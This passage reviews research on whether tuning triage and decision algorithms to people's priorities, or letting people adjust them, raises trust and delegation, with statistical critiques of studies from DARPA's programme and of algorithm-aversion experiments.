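| Function fitted to pairwise choices | Probably similar, but less if the pairs are well chosen | Extends the same weights | One weight per feature, and how close the choice was |
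| Case-based reasoning | 5,000 scored cases in the insurance test, which need not come from the person, and a target | Uses the nearest cases, however distant | The retrieved cases and the simulated outcomes |

When one person's record is short, statisticians usually supplement it with data from other people. Suppose a medic chose the lives-saving option on five of six probes (83%), and medics in general choose it 60% of the time. An estimate that gives the group average as much weight as six probes puts this medic at 72%. After 40 probes with the same share of lives-saving choices, the estimate would be about 80%. Using group data reduces the error on average, but it moves the estimates for unusual medics towards the group average, and tuning matters most for those medics. Cohn and colleagues' calibration method avoids this problem because it takes only the scale from other people.

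The two approaches fail differently when a case is unlike the earlier ones. In the kidney example, the weights imply that eight dependent children count for as much as fifty years of life, even if the person only ever compared patients with up to three children. Nothing in the equation's output shows that the case is outside that range. A case-based system also always finds a nearest case, but it has to calculate the distance to that case, so it could warn the medic or hand the decision back when the distance is large. Language models can at least process a description of something that no past case contains, though their own leanings may then shape the answer where the person's decisions give no guidance.

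Rauch and colleagues argue that their system can show the reasoning behind a decision as weighted factors for and against it, while an explanation of a neural network's decision has to be constructed afterwards. This is an advantage because the retrieved cases did determine the choice. A medic can look at three old cases and say that one was a mistake, but would find it much harder to check the similarity weights that selected those three from 5,000. A regression equation is easier to read in full, but its weights can mislead when cues overlap. For instance, if badly injured patients nearly always have low blood pressure, the regression may give most of the weight to either cue, although the medic looks at both.

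## Do people trust an algorithm more, and hand it more decisions, when it decides as they would?

DARPA expects people to trust an algorithm more, and hand it more decisions, when it closely matches how they decide. But a medic could still not want an algorithm to decide for him, even if it closely reproduces his choices. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, argue that researchers have to test whether people trust aligned systems more, since much of the field's effort goes into training those systems.

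In most experiments so far, people gave slightly higher trust ratings to a decision-maker that chose as they would. The effect was much larger when medics chose between two algorithms, but they had to pick one and couldn't keep the decision for themselves.

### The first tests with medical professionals

In the earliest of these experiments, Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics, who answered probes about two attributes, lives saved and quality of life, in text and in virtual reality. A language model and a case-based system then produced decisions for 14 to 16 targets. The participants read the decisions without knowing who or what had made them, rated how much they trusted each decision-maker, and said how willing they would be to delegate similar decisions to it. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

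A null result from 32 people is weak evidence that there is no effect. If each person gave a single rating, researchers would need about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22, the size a later test found among medics. Collecting several ratings per person reduces that number, but this study could still easily have missed a small effect. The team attributed the null result to its measurements rather than to the small sample.

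In the next study, the researchers added the severity scores and showed participants the options each decision-maker had rejected. This time, alignment predicted both trust and delegation for lives saved. For quality of life, it did so only when they rescored the same answers afterwards with their calibration method.

A team that keeps improving its measures until the expected effect appears will sometimes find a false one. Cohn and colleagues tested the link with trust six times, for two attributes in two studies and again after the rescoring. If there were no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the six would be significant by chance about 26% of the time. The true figure is somewhat different because the rescored tests reuse the same answers, but these studies alone would be weak evidence for the effect.

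### Later tests in the programme

McVay and colleagues ran a better test. They recruited 75 military medical staff, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and analysed the results of 64. Each participant first answered probe questions, which the researchers used to profile how that person makes decisions. The researchers then presented the decisions of a baseline algorithm, an aligned one tuned to the available target closest to the participant's profile, and a misaligned one tuned to the target furthest from it. Participants rated their trust in each.

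Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of 0.22 when the algorithms had a target for one attribute (63 people and 189 ratings) and 0.23 when they had targets for several (64 people and 256 ratings). Both correlations are statistically significant, but alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Both are also below DARPA's goals of 0.3 and 0.5. DARPA set those goals for an intraclass correlation, which is normally no higher than an ordinary correlation on the same data, so the results would probably miss the goals on that measure too.

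The design also makes the correlation stronger than it would be in everyday use. The researchers chose the best and worst available matches for each person, and a wide range of alignment produces a higher correlation than a narrow one. Alignment would probably predict even less of a surgeon's trust if a hospital were choosing between two algorithms that both matched the surgeon fairly well.

The delegation result is much more impressive. Participants who had to choose between the aligned and baseline algorithms chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which meets DARPA's second-phase goal. The analysis covers 256 choices by 64 people. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if all the choices were independent, and about 9 points in the worst case, where each person always chose the same way. In both cases, the true figure is far above 50%, though the sample is too small to show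 that it is above 85%.

Better alignment also made medics more likely to choose the aligned algorithm. Each extra unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.75, so a medic who would otherwise choose it half the time would choose it about 73% of the time. McVay and colleagues don't specify the unit. If one unit is the whole scale from no match to a perfect one, a realistic improvement would have a much smaller effect.

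*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published online in October 2025 by the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, reports similar findings from two other studies in the programme. In one, which used a mass-casualty scenario, a closer match between person and algorithm predicted more trust for six attributes. The other used more realistic medicine and added two kinds of algorithm, and a closer match predicted both more trust and more willingness to use the AI.

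These studies extend the finding beyond the two attributes that Cohn and colleagues tested. They followed a four-page conference paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025). Amy Summerville and Alice Leung worked on both that paper and McVay's evaluation, so these are repeated findings from the same research effort rather than independent confirmation.

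The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with military medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025, using the programme's own equipment and methods. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, researchers measured each medic's priorities on a desktop and then in virtual reality. The medics reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or opposed their own, and considered whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. The March 2026 announcement describes the design but gives no results.

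### How a weak correlation fits with an 85% choice rate

A medic's trust rating depends partly on the algorithm and partly on how generously the medic rates. Differences in generosity weaken the correlation across all ratings, but they don't affect the choice rate, because each medic chooses between two algorithms. For example, one medic might give the baseline algorithm a 2 and the aligned one a 3, while another gives them a 5 and a 6. Both prefer the aligned algorithm, but the second medic rates the baseline higher than the first rates the aligned one.

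A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Let $d$ be the amount that alignment adds to a medic's rating, $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation of the medics' general rating levels, and $\sigma_e$ that of the random variation from one rating to the next. If half of the ratings are for the aligned algorithm and half for the baseline, the correlation between alignment and trust is

$$r=\frac{d/2}{\sqrt{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2+d^2/4}}$$

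and the probability that a medic prefers the aligned algorithm is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma_e\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The general rating level, $\sigma_p$, doesn't appear in the second formula because it cancels out when a medic compares two algorithms.

Suppose that alignment adds half a point, the medics' general levels have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.34. The correlation is then 0.23, and medics prefer the aligned algorithm 85% of the time. If researchers knew each medic's general level and subtracted it, the correlation would rise to about 0.59. These inputs are illustrative and show only that the two results are compatible, but they suggest that the low correlation may reflect medics' rating habits as much as alignment.

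### Explanations and alignment

An algorithm that gives reasons might earn trust even from a medic who would have chosen differently. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested this as part of DARPA's programme. They recruited 263 people without medical training, 218 from Reddit and 45 from Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Participants made choices in four triage scenarios, then saw similar scenarios, with different injuries and patients, in which an invented decision-maker made either the same choice or the opposite one. They rated their trust on a five-point scale. One group could click to see an explanation, another saw it automatically, and a third received none.

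People trusted a decision-maker more when it chose as they had. The correlation between matching and trust was 0.15 in the Reddit sample and 0.22 in the other, which is close to the figure for military medics. The significance of these correlations is overstated, because the reported levels match a calculation that treats each person's eight ratings as coming from eight different people. Smith and colleagues also ran a regression that accounts for the repeated ratings, and a matching choice remained significant in it (odds ratio 1.87, p = 0.02).

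A matching choice multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 1.87. If 40% of ratings for an opposing decision-maker were "agree" or better, about 55% of ratings for a matching one would be. Smith and colleagues incorrectly write that a matching choice makes a high rating 1.87 times as likely.

Their paper also states that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision-maker. The regression doesn't support this. The effect of alignment doesn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.89 and p = 0.36), and the estimates lean the other way. The 1.87 applies only to the group with the button, but the figures for the other two groups can be calculated from the paper's coefficients. For people who received no explanation, the figure is $e^{0.63+0.34}=2.64$.

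| Group | Odds ratio for a matching choice |
|---|---|
| Explanation behind a button | 1.87 |
| Explanation on display | 1.97 |
| No explanation | 2.64 |

Alignment therefore made the most difference where there was no explanation. By the same coefficients, showing an explanation rather than none multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5 when the decision-maker had chosen the opposite option, but by only 1.1 when it had chosen the same one. If this pattern is real, explanations help people accept a choice they disagree with, and people who already agree don't need one. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

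The benefit of explanations in general is also uncertain. Participants given no explanation gave lower ratings than those who could open one with a button, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). Displaying the explanation without the button made practically no difference. Smith and colleagues overstate the evidence when they count the lower ratings as support for their hypothesis that explanations raise trust.

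An explanation can also be tuned to a person separately from the decision. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations that fit a person's own criteria can steer that person's decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. A program could give a medic who cares about saving the most lives a lives-saved argument for any choice at all. If the medic trusted it more as a result, the higher rating would not mean that the program's choices matched the medic's priorities. Researchers who want to measure the effect of matching decisions should therefore leave explanations out, as Cohn and colleagues did, or keep them constant.

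### Agreeing on the decision or on the reasons

Two medics might treat the same comrade first, one out of loyalty and the other because the comrade can return to duty soonest. An algorithm tuned to match the second medic's choices could easily explain them as loyalty. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement on choices from agreement on reasons, using everyday dilemmas instead of triage.

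They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a standard questionnaire about values, then showed them eight dilemmas in which two of those values conflict. In one, the choice is between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a person who puts caring for others above achievement, the questionnaire implies a preference for the party. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma:

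- One recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend, so it matched both the decision and the reasons.
- One recommended the party because going would strengthen the person's reputation, so it matched only the decision.
- One recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself, so it matched only the reasons.

When asked which advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the one that matched only their decision 29%. The reasons-only advisor's lead over each of the others was significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people who ask for advice may want to hear an alternative, as long as it starts from something they care about.

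The result might instead reflect measurement error, because the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking what the person would do. Someone who cares deeply about friends might still stay at home before an important presentation. An advisor classed as matching only that person's reasons would then match their decision too. Such errors would make full agreement look less popular than it is. Asking participants for their own decision first, as Smith and colleagues did, would avoid these errors.

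In the next part of the experiment, participants imagined using the same advisors for new tasks, such as replying to an apology, screening job candidates or dividing a donation between charities. They could have an advisor give advice, draft a message or act on their behalf, and this time they could also refuse all three. The table shows how often they refused and, when they didn't, how often they chose each option.

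| Task | Refused all advisors | Matched both | Matched decision only | Matched reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about a dilemma | Not an option | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Advice on a personal matter | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Advice on a matter affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Drafting advice to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Acting in a personal matter | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
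| Acting in a matter affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

Across the new tasks, participants no longer preferred the reasons-only advisor, and the balance between it and the fully matching advisor shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the latter. This may be because people can ignore advice but have to live with the outcome of a decision they delegate. But participants hadn't seen what the advisors would do in the new tasks and had to rely on their impressions of the earlier replies, which could also explain the shift.

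When the advisor was to act, participants' choices split almost equally, so neither kind of agreement made a detectable difference to delegation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 85% among military medics, because every advisor in Park's experiment matched the participant in at least one way, and there was no baseline. The estimates are also imprecise. For acting, the true gap between the fully matching advisor and the one that matched only on decisions could be as large as 11 to 13 points in either direction.

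### When people can keep the decision

The clearest result in Park's experiment is that people refused more often as the advisor's role grew. They rejected all the advisors in 12% of cases when they wanted only advice, 27% when they wanted a draft, and 38% when the advisor would act for them. The figures for advice and action come from the same six tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the 26-point gap between them.

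Medics in McVay's forced choice could not refuse both algorithms. As an illustration, if they had refused as often as Park's participants refused to let an advisor act, and 85% of the rest had chosen the aligned algorithm, it would have received about 53% of the decisions. The actual rate for triage could be higher or lower, because an exhausted medic with forty casualties has more reason to delegate than someone answering an apology, but also far more at stake.

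Lee's (2024) master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, let people keep their own decision in a triage task. The 132 participants, mostly recruited at a university, played a doctor who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of illness. Participants had to collect as many points as possible while keeping their relationship total at least 10 points above their profit total. For each point they fell short of that margin, the clinic would lose 10% of its clients.

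After choosing their patients, participants learned the point totals of a partner, supposedly a person or an automated system, and could adopt the partner's selection in place of their own. Of the 66 people whose partner shared their assigned goals, 39 switched to the partner's selection, compared with none of the 66 whose partner had different goals.

The difference of 39 to 0 is mostly a result of the scoring, so it is weaker evidence for alignment than it appears. The partner with different goals had missed the 10-point target, so anyone who accepted its selection would have received the penalty. The partner with the same goals offered the best score possible under the rules. A participant who cared only about the score would have behaved in much the same way, and difficult decisions have no such score.

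Some of the 27 people who turned down the partner with the same goals also had goals of their own. Of all 132 participants, 38 put the sickest patients first, although the instructions didn't ask for this, so the "aligned" partner didn't really share their goals. Several said that anyone in healthcare should do the same. Others refused without any such disagreement. Ten participants had found the best solution themselves, so their partner's totals were identical to their own, but only five of them delegated. Lee's task had no time limit and participants had already done the work, so delegation saved them no time or effort. Medics under pressure might delegate more readily.

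### Does it matter that an algorithm decided?

Participants in Cohn's experiments and the British trial didn't know they were judging an algorithm. Hiding this was sensible, because it kept their general opinions about AI from influencing their ratings. But a medic in the field will know that he is delegating to an algorithm, and people often prefer a human. *Who is more trustworthy?*, a study of how patients view triage by AI and by human doctors, cites many earlier studies in which patients preferred human care. It attributes this preference partly to the machine's lack of empathy and to reasoning that is hard to follow.

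Lee's thesis gives some evidence on whether people delegate differently to a person and a machine that share their goals. Of the 39 people who delegated to a partner with the same goals, 24 believed it was a person and 15 believed it was automated. Lee reports no significant difference, but that test compares 24 with 15 and leaves out the people who declined to delegate. If the groups were equal in size, 73% delegated to the person and 45% to the automated system, and an ordinary test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02. This suggests that when a partner shares their goals, most people may delegate to a person but fewer than half to a machine. The calculation was made after the fact, so it is only a lead for further research.

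The participants' reasons make this plausible. Some accepted a human partner's selection to spare the partner's feelings or help the partner's career. Many expected to be able to discuss the decision with a person, but few expected this of an automated system. Tuning does not address concern for a partner. Language models could help with the lack of discussion, since a medic can ask one to justify its choice, at least when there is time.

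Blind ratings therefore probably overstate how much medics would trust a decision-maker they knew was an algorithm. The ratings could still accurately measure the difference that alignment makes, if knowing this lowers trust in aligned and baseline algorithms equally. Researchers could check by telling half of the participants that they are rating algorithms.

### Agreement as a sign of competence

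People may trust an algorithm that decides as they would because they take agreement as proof that it is good at the job. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians looked for agreement with their own judgement, along with evidence of validation and consistent performance, before deciding whether to rely on the model. One said, "Everything fits with my own clinical judgment from what I've seen." *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study of a program that helps to rule out heart disease, similarly found that trust depended on how well the program's results fitted clinicians' intuitions and patients' experience of their illness.

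It is reasonable for people to trust an algorithm more when it agrees with them if there is a right answer. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and doesn't know whether a new program is right 90% or 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the doctor will agree with the better program on 74% of cases and with the worse one on 56%. If the program was equally likely to be either one at first, five agreements in a row raise the probability that it is the better one from 50% to about 80%.

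Agreement about priorities is not evidence that an algorithm has good medical knowledge. If a medic and an algorithm both favour comrades, for example, the algorithm may still be unable to recognise internal bleeding. The medic may trust its medical judgement anyway, because a triage decision combines medical facts and priorities and the medic sees only the result. Trust would then rise with alignment for a bad reason, and the medic could end up relying on an algorithm that shares their priorities but has poor medical knowledge.

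McVay's comparison between an aligned and a baseline algorithm reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The two are the same kind of program with the same medical knowledge, so the aligned one isn't more skilled, but medics may prefer it because they think it is. To find out, researchers would have to vary skill and priorities separately and ask medics to rate each. The most useful test would be an algorithm that shares a medic's priorities but makes obvious medical mistakes. If medics still preferred it to a skilled algorithm with different priorities, tuning would be dangerous.

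Someone who delegates rationally would weigh both how closely an algorithm's values match their own and how accurate it is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* models the value of delegating as depending on the match in values, the accuracy of the other party's beliefs, and what it can do. In this model, delegating every kind of problem is rational only if the values match almost perfectly. For a particular kind of problem, it can be best to delegate even to a badly matched agent if that agent is much more accurate or has better options. The triage experiments compare algorithms of roughly equal accuracy, so they show which one medics prefer, but not how much accuracy medics would give up for a closer match.

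### A personal match or a popular choice

Cohn and colleagues argue that they could attribute any variation in trust to alignment because the decision-makers were anonymous and everybody saw the same scenarios. They overlook the possibility that some decisions are more popular than others.

Suppose nine out of ten medics dislike favouritism towards comrades and one is inclined to it. Researchers show each of them an impartial algorithm and one that favours comrades. All ten prefer the impartial one, including the medic who would favour comrades himself but doesn't think a machine should. That algorithm matches nine of the ten, so the researchers would report that 90% chose the aligned algorithm, even though none of them chose it because it matched them.

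This probably doesn't explain all of McVay's result. Untuned language models already lean towards choices that most people find respectable, so popularity should often help the baseline. The multi-attribute targets also combine several priorities, so one setting is less likely to be everyone's favourite. But popularity could still explain effects for attributes such as lives saved, where most participants may well be on the same side. Cohn and colleagues first found an effect for that attribute. Smith's experiment has the same weakness if most participants chose the same option.

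A fairer test would have each medic judge two algorithms, one tuned to that medic and one tuned to a randomly chosen colleague. Each algorithm would be the match for one medic and the mismatch for another, so a generally popular algorithm would raise the ratings of matches and mismatches equally. Any remaining preference for matched algorithms would then be due to the match. McVay's design comes close to this if the participants' profiles are well spread out, because the target furthest from one medic may be the closest to another.

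### People who delegate more and people who delegate less

Some people rely on a machine more readily than others do, whatever it decides. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) cites research that links reliance on AI to demographics and personality, and examines whether a person's usual way of making decisions also matters. In the interviews about the heart-disease program, six of the 20 patients said they trusted scientific innovations and data-driven models in general and would therefore trust this one.

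*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* reports that people trusted an AI's moral verdicts more when the verdicts fitted their own beliefs. People with a positive attitude to AI also trusted the verdicts more, thought them fairer, and were occasionally more willing to act on them, which could partly offset a mismatch in beliefs. An enthusiast might therefore trust a badly matched algorithm more than a sceptic trusts a well-matched one. In the model of medics' ratings, attitudes to AI are part of the general level, so they weaken the correlation between alignment and trust without changing which algorithm a given person prefers.

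People's existing attitudes toward letting a machine decide matter a great deal for delegation. Alignment can change what people do only if they are neither firmly opposed to delegating nor eager to do it. A medic who would never let a machine decide won't change his mind because it decides as he would, and one who gladly hands over decisions may not check whether it does.

Park and colleagues also found that people who clearly put one value above another refused more often than people whose values were nearly balanced. The third with the most balanced values refused in 5% of choices about advice and 16% of choices about drafting, compared with 17% and 41% for the third with the strongest priorities. Refusals to let an advisor act were common in all groups, and their link to the strength of people's priorities was not significant. The analysis was exploratory and the tasks were not medical.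 If the pattern holds for medics, though, those with the most distinctive priorities may be the hardest to persuade to use a tuned algorithm, even though they have the most to gain from one.

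## Does being able to adjust an algorithm make people more willing to delegate?

The medics in McVay's evaluation chose the aligned algorithm over the baseline 85% of the time, but researchers had tuned it for them. None of the participants in the triage experiments could change a setting. The medics preferred a tuned algorithm, which someone has already set to match a person. A tunable algorithm lets the user change its settings, whether or not it currently matches that user.

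If people delegate because the algorithm matches their priorities, a hospital could measure its surgeons' priorities and lock the settings. But a few adjustable settings might work as well as a long series of probes if people delegate because they have some control.

### Separating the match from the control

An experiment could separate the effect of adjustable settings from the effect of an algorithm that matches the person. It would randomly assign people to four groups, with an algorithm that either matches them or doesn't and has either adjustable or fixed settings. Everyone could delegate the decision or make it themselves. The table gives invented delegation rates for such an experiment.

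| | Fixed | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 60% | 70% |
| Unmatched | 40% | 65% |

In this example, a match adds 20 percentage points when the settings are fixed. Control adds 10 points for people who already have a match and 25 points for those who don't, perhaps because they expect to correct the mismatch. The triage experiments compared matched and unmatched algorithms only with fixed settings, so they don't measure what control adds.

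An unmatched algorithm may become matched once people start adjusting it. Researchers could ask people to decide whether to delegate before anyone changes the settings, so that only the prospect of control can affect the decision. To study what happens after the settings are changed, they could pair people with similar profiles, let one person in each pair choose the settings, and give the other the same settings without a choice. The settings would then fit both people about equally well.

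The experiment would also need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference between the two effects of control. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 medics in all. Even with 100 people per group, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 10 points, so researchers would probably miss it.

### Changing an algorithm's forecasts

The best-known evidence on control comes from forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know that it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted 20 high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model, and the researchers truthfully told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles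 on average.

Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could replace any ten of the 20 forecasts.

The size of the adjustment people could make hardly affected whether they chose the model. In an online experiment with 816 people, 71% chose the model when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust it. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't correct much of an average error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control but not necessarily much, though they acknowledge that an even smaller limit might put people off.

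Being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to rely on another person's. In a further experiment, being allowed to make changes of up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

Other researchers have replicated the main result with different tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) had 157 German students forecast a share price. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a preregistered study, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals.

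| Study | What people could change | Chose the fixed algorithm | Chose the adjustable algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Each forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Each forecast, by up to €5 (average price €100) | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Each forecast, by up to 50 bicycles (average demand 190) | 51% | 74% |

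The effect is large and fairly consistent, but it isn't strictly an effect on delegation, because someone who may alter every forecast has kept part of the decision. It is also unclear what would count as a slight adjustment in triage. A forecast can move from 60 to 62, but a medic who changes which of two casualties comes first has reversed the algorithm's choice. The nearest equivalent is the version in which people could replace ten of the 20 forecasts, since a medic could also be given a limited number of overrides.

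In another of Dietvorst's experiments, which is more relevant to delegation, 818 people had to use the model for ten forecasts, and only some could adjust it. For the next ten, they could choose their method. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having some control for a period may therefore make people more willing to give up control.

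However, the people without control had made no forecasts in the first round, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate their own would be. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made that group prefer their own judgement. A fairer comparison would have both groups make forecasts and see their errors before choosing.

### Changing how an algorithm decides

*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) distinguishes "outcome control", the ability to appeal or modify an algorithm's predictions, from "process control", control over how the tool is developed. Setting a target is closer to process control, because the medic influences how the algorithm will choose but leaves each choice to it. Most of the evidence for the benefits of control concerns outcome control.

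In Gubaydullina's experiment, one group could adjust the program's forecasts, while another could only choose, once, how heavily the program weighed investors' sentiment, at one of four levels. In the second group, 58% chose the program, compared with 44% in a group with no influence, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.144). Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over results and that influence over the process isn't enough.

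Their data don't establish this. The 58% is also not significantly different from the 69% who chose the program when they could adjust its forecasts (p is about 0.25). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the sentiment setting is roughly −5 to +33 percentage points, so the setting could have had no effect or as large an effect as adjusting the forecasts. The instructions also gave sentiment a lower influence rating than the other three factors, and the researchers admit that this may have made control over it seem of little value.

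In a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) report that people were less averse to an algorithm when they could choose the training algorithm, the procedure by which the model learns from data. Choosing which facts the model used did not help. Combining this kind of control over the process with control over the outcome, the ability to adjust the model's predictions, was no more effective than either alone, which fits Dietvorst's finding that a little control is enough. But they only partly replicated the effect of outcome control, and they warn about problems with reproducibility.

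Settling the process beforehand may have another benefit. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which letting users choose the model and its settings made them more satisfied and led them to change the results less afterwards. If this holds in triage, a medic who had set the priorities might override fewer decisions.

All these settings concern what makes a forecast accurate. The weight on investors' sentiment reflects a belief about share prices, which the next price can support or contradict, whereas a target for merit focus reflects what the medic thinks should count in triage. People may want control over settings that reflect their values more than over technical ones. If so, the forecasting experiments would underestimate how much being able to tune a triage algorithm affects medics' willingness to delegate to it.

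Who else can steer the system may also matter. In four randomised experiments, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024, *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator*) tested how far people's trust in an AI system's creator carries over to the system. More trust carried over when the creator could steer the system, and less when the user could steer it or when the system was more autonomous.

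This doesn't mean users trust a system less when they can steer it. Suppose people rate their trust in the creator and in the system on a seven-point scale, and both ratings average 4. Without user steering, each extra point of trust in the creator adds 0.6 points of trust in the system; with steering, it adds 0.3. A medic who gives the creator a 2 would then rate the system 2.8 without steering and 3.4 with it. A medic who gives the creator a 6 would rate it 5.2 without steering and 4.6 with it. Steering therefore raises trust in the system for the medic who distrusts the creator and lowers it for the one who trusts the creator, while the average stays the same.

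### Would people rather have a match or control?

Keswani and colleagues asked people to rank six kinds of AI for allocating kidneys and for driving cars. They analysed 142 Americans' answers, and among the systems that were easy to understand, the survey crossed matched or unmatched reasoning with modifiable or unmodifiable reasoning. It told participants to assume that all the systems were equally accurate. The most common order was:

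1. an AI that reasons as the person would want to, and that the person can modify;
2. the same AI without the ability to modify it;
3. a modifiable AI that reasons very differently from the person.

In this ranking, people preferred an algorithm that reasoned as they did but couldn't be modified to one they could modify but that reasoned differently. However, the survey said the reasoning of the modifiable system would "remain fundamentally different" from the participant's own, so participants couldn't hope to tune it until it matched. They could hope to do that with a real tunable algorithm, so the survey probably understates how much people value control. The ranking also doesn't show how strongly people preferred the second system to the third, and ranking imaginary systems isn't the same as handing over a decision.

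People also wanted control. More than half rated the ability to adjust the AI's reasoning as essential or very desirable. In a separate question, they rated from 0 to 5 how much various qualities affected their trust in an AI. Being able to adjust its strategy in advance mattered 0.55 points more when the stakes were high than when they were low, and having it decide as they would mattered 0.37 points more. The two confidence intervals overlap a lot, so this is not evidence that high stakes increase the importance of control more than the importance of a match.

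People may accept less control over an algorithm if the results are good enough. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) ran three experiments in which 841 people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic matters. The descriptions varied in how much control the user would keep and how much the user would benefit. Both affected the choice, to different degrees in different contexts, and there was little sign that people disliked algorithms in general. It isn't known how medics would weigh control against results.

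*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. In written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final word. They were also less willing to automate tasks involving physical health than tasks involving travel or communication. DARPA originally aimed to take the human "off the loop", which would deny people the final word, so some people who welcome a tunable algorithm may still refuse to delegate to it.

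### Four explanations for the effect of control

Control could raise delegation in several ways, and each explanation makes different predictions.

| Explanation | Who should respond to control? | What else should happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Better fit | People whose algorithm matches them badly | Larger permitted changes lead to more delegation |
| A sense of control | Everyone, even people with a perfect match | The effect appears before anyone adjusts anything |
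| Learning how the algorithm behaves | People who have practised with the settings | The effect grows with use and lasts after the settings are locked |
| Responsibility | People who expect to answer for the result | Delegation rises or falls depending on whether they want to share responsibility or escape it |

Dietvorst's results are easier to explain by a sense of control than by a better fit. Letting participants adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them adjust by up to 10. Participants also chose the model before seeing any of its forecasts for the students they would judge, so they couldn't have been reacting to an improvement. Fit could still matter more in triage, because a change of priorities can reverse a decision.

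The clearest test of whether a sense of control makes people more willing to delegate would be a setting that has no effect on the algorithm. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that developers could give users only the illusion of control, to gain acceptance without making the forecasts worse. Researchers could do this in an experiment and tell participants afterwards. In the field it would be dangerous and dishonest, because a medic would delegate decisions believing wrongly that the algorithm used the priorities they had set.

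If control works because people learn how an algorithm behaves, explaining the algorithm should have some of the same effect. Bohlen tested this by showing half of the participants graphs of how weather and time affected the model's predictions. Of the people who had to choose between the model and their own predictions, 64% chose the model after seeing the graphs and 60% chose it without them, a difference well within chance. But participants saw general graphs once and may not have studied them, so the experiment is weak evidence against the idea that control works because people learn through practice.

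*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that users can practise with. It organises a seminar series by email, and the user approves or edits its plans. If a speaker asks to appear by video and no rule covers this, the system pauses and prompts the user for a decision. If the user replies that video is allowed, the system saves the answer as a rule for later cases. Over two days in a laboratory, ten participants became more comfortable delegating tasks and relied on the system more.

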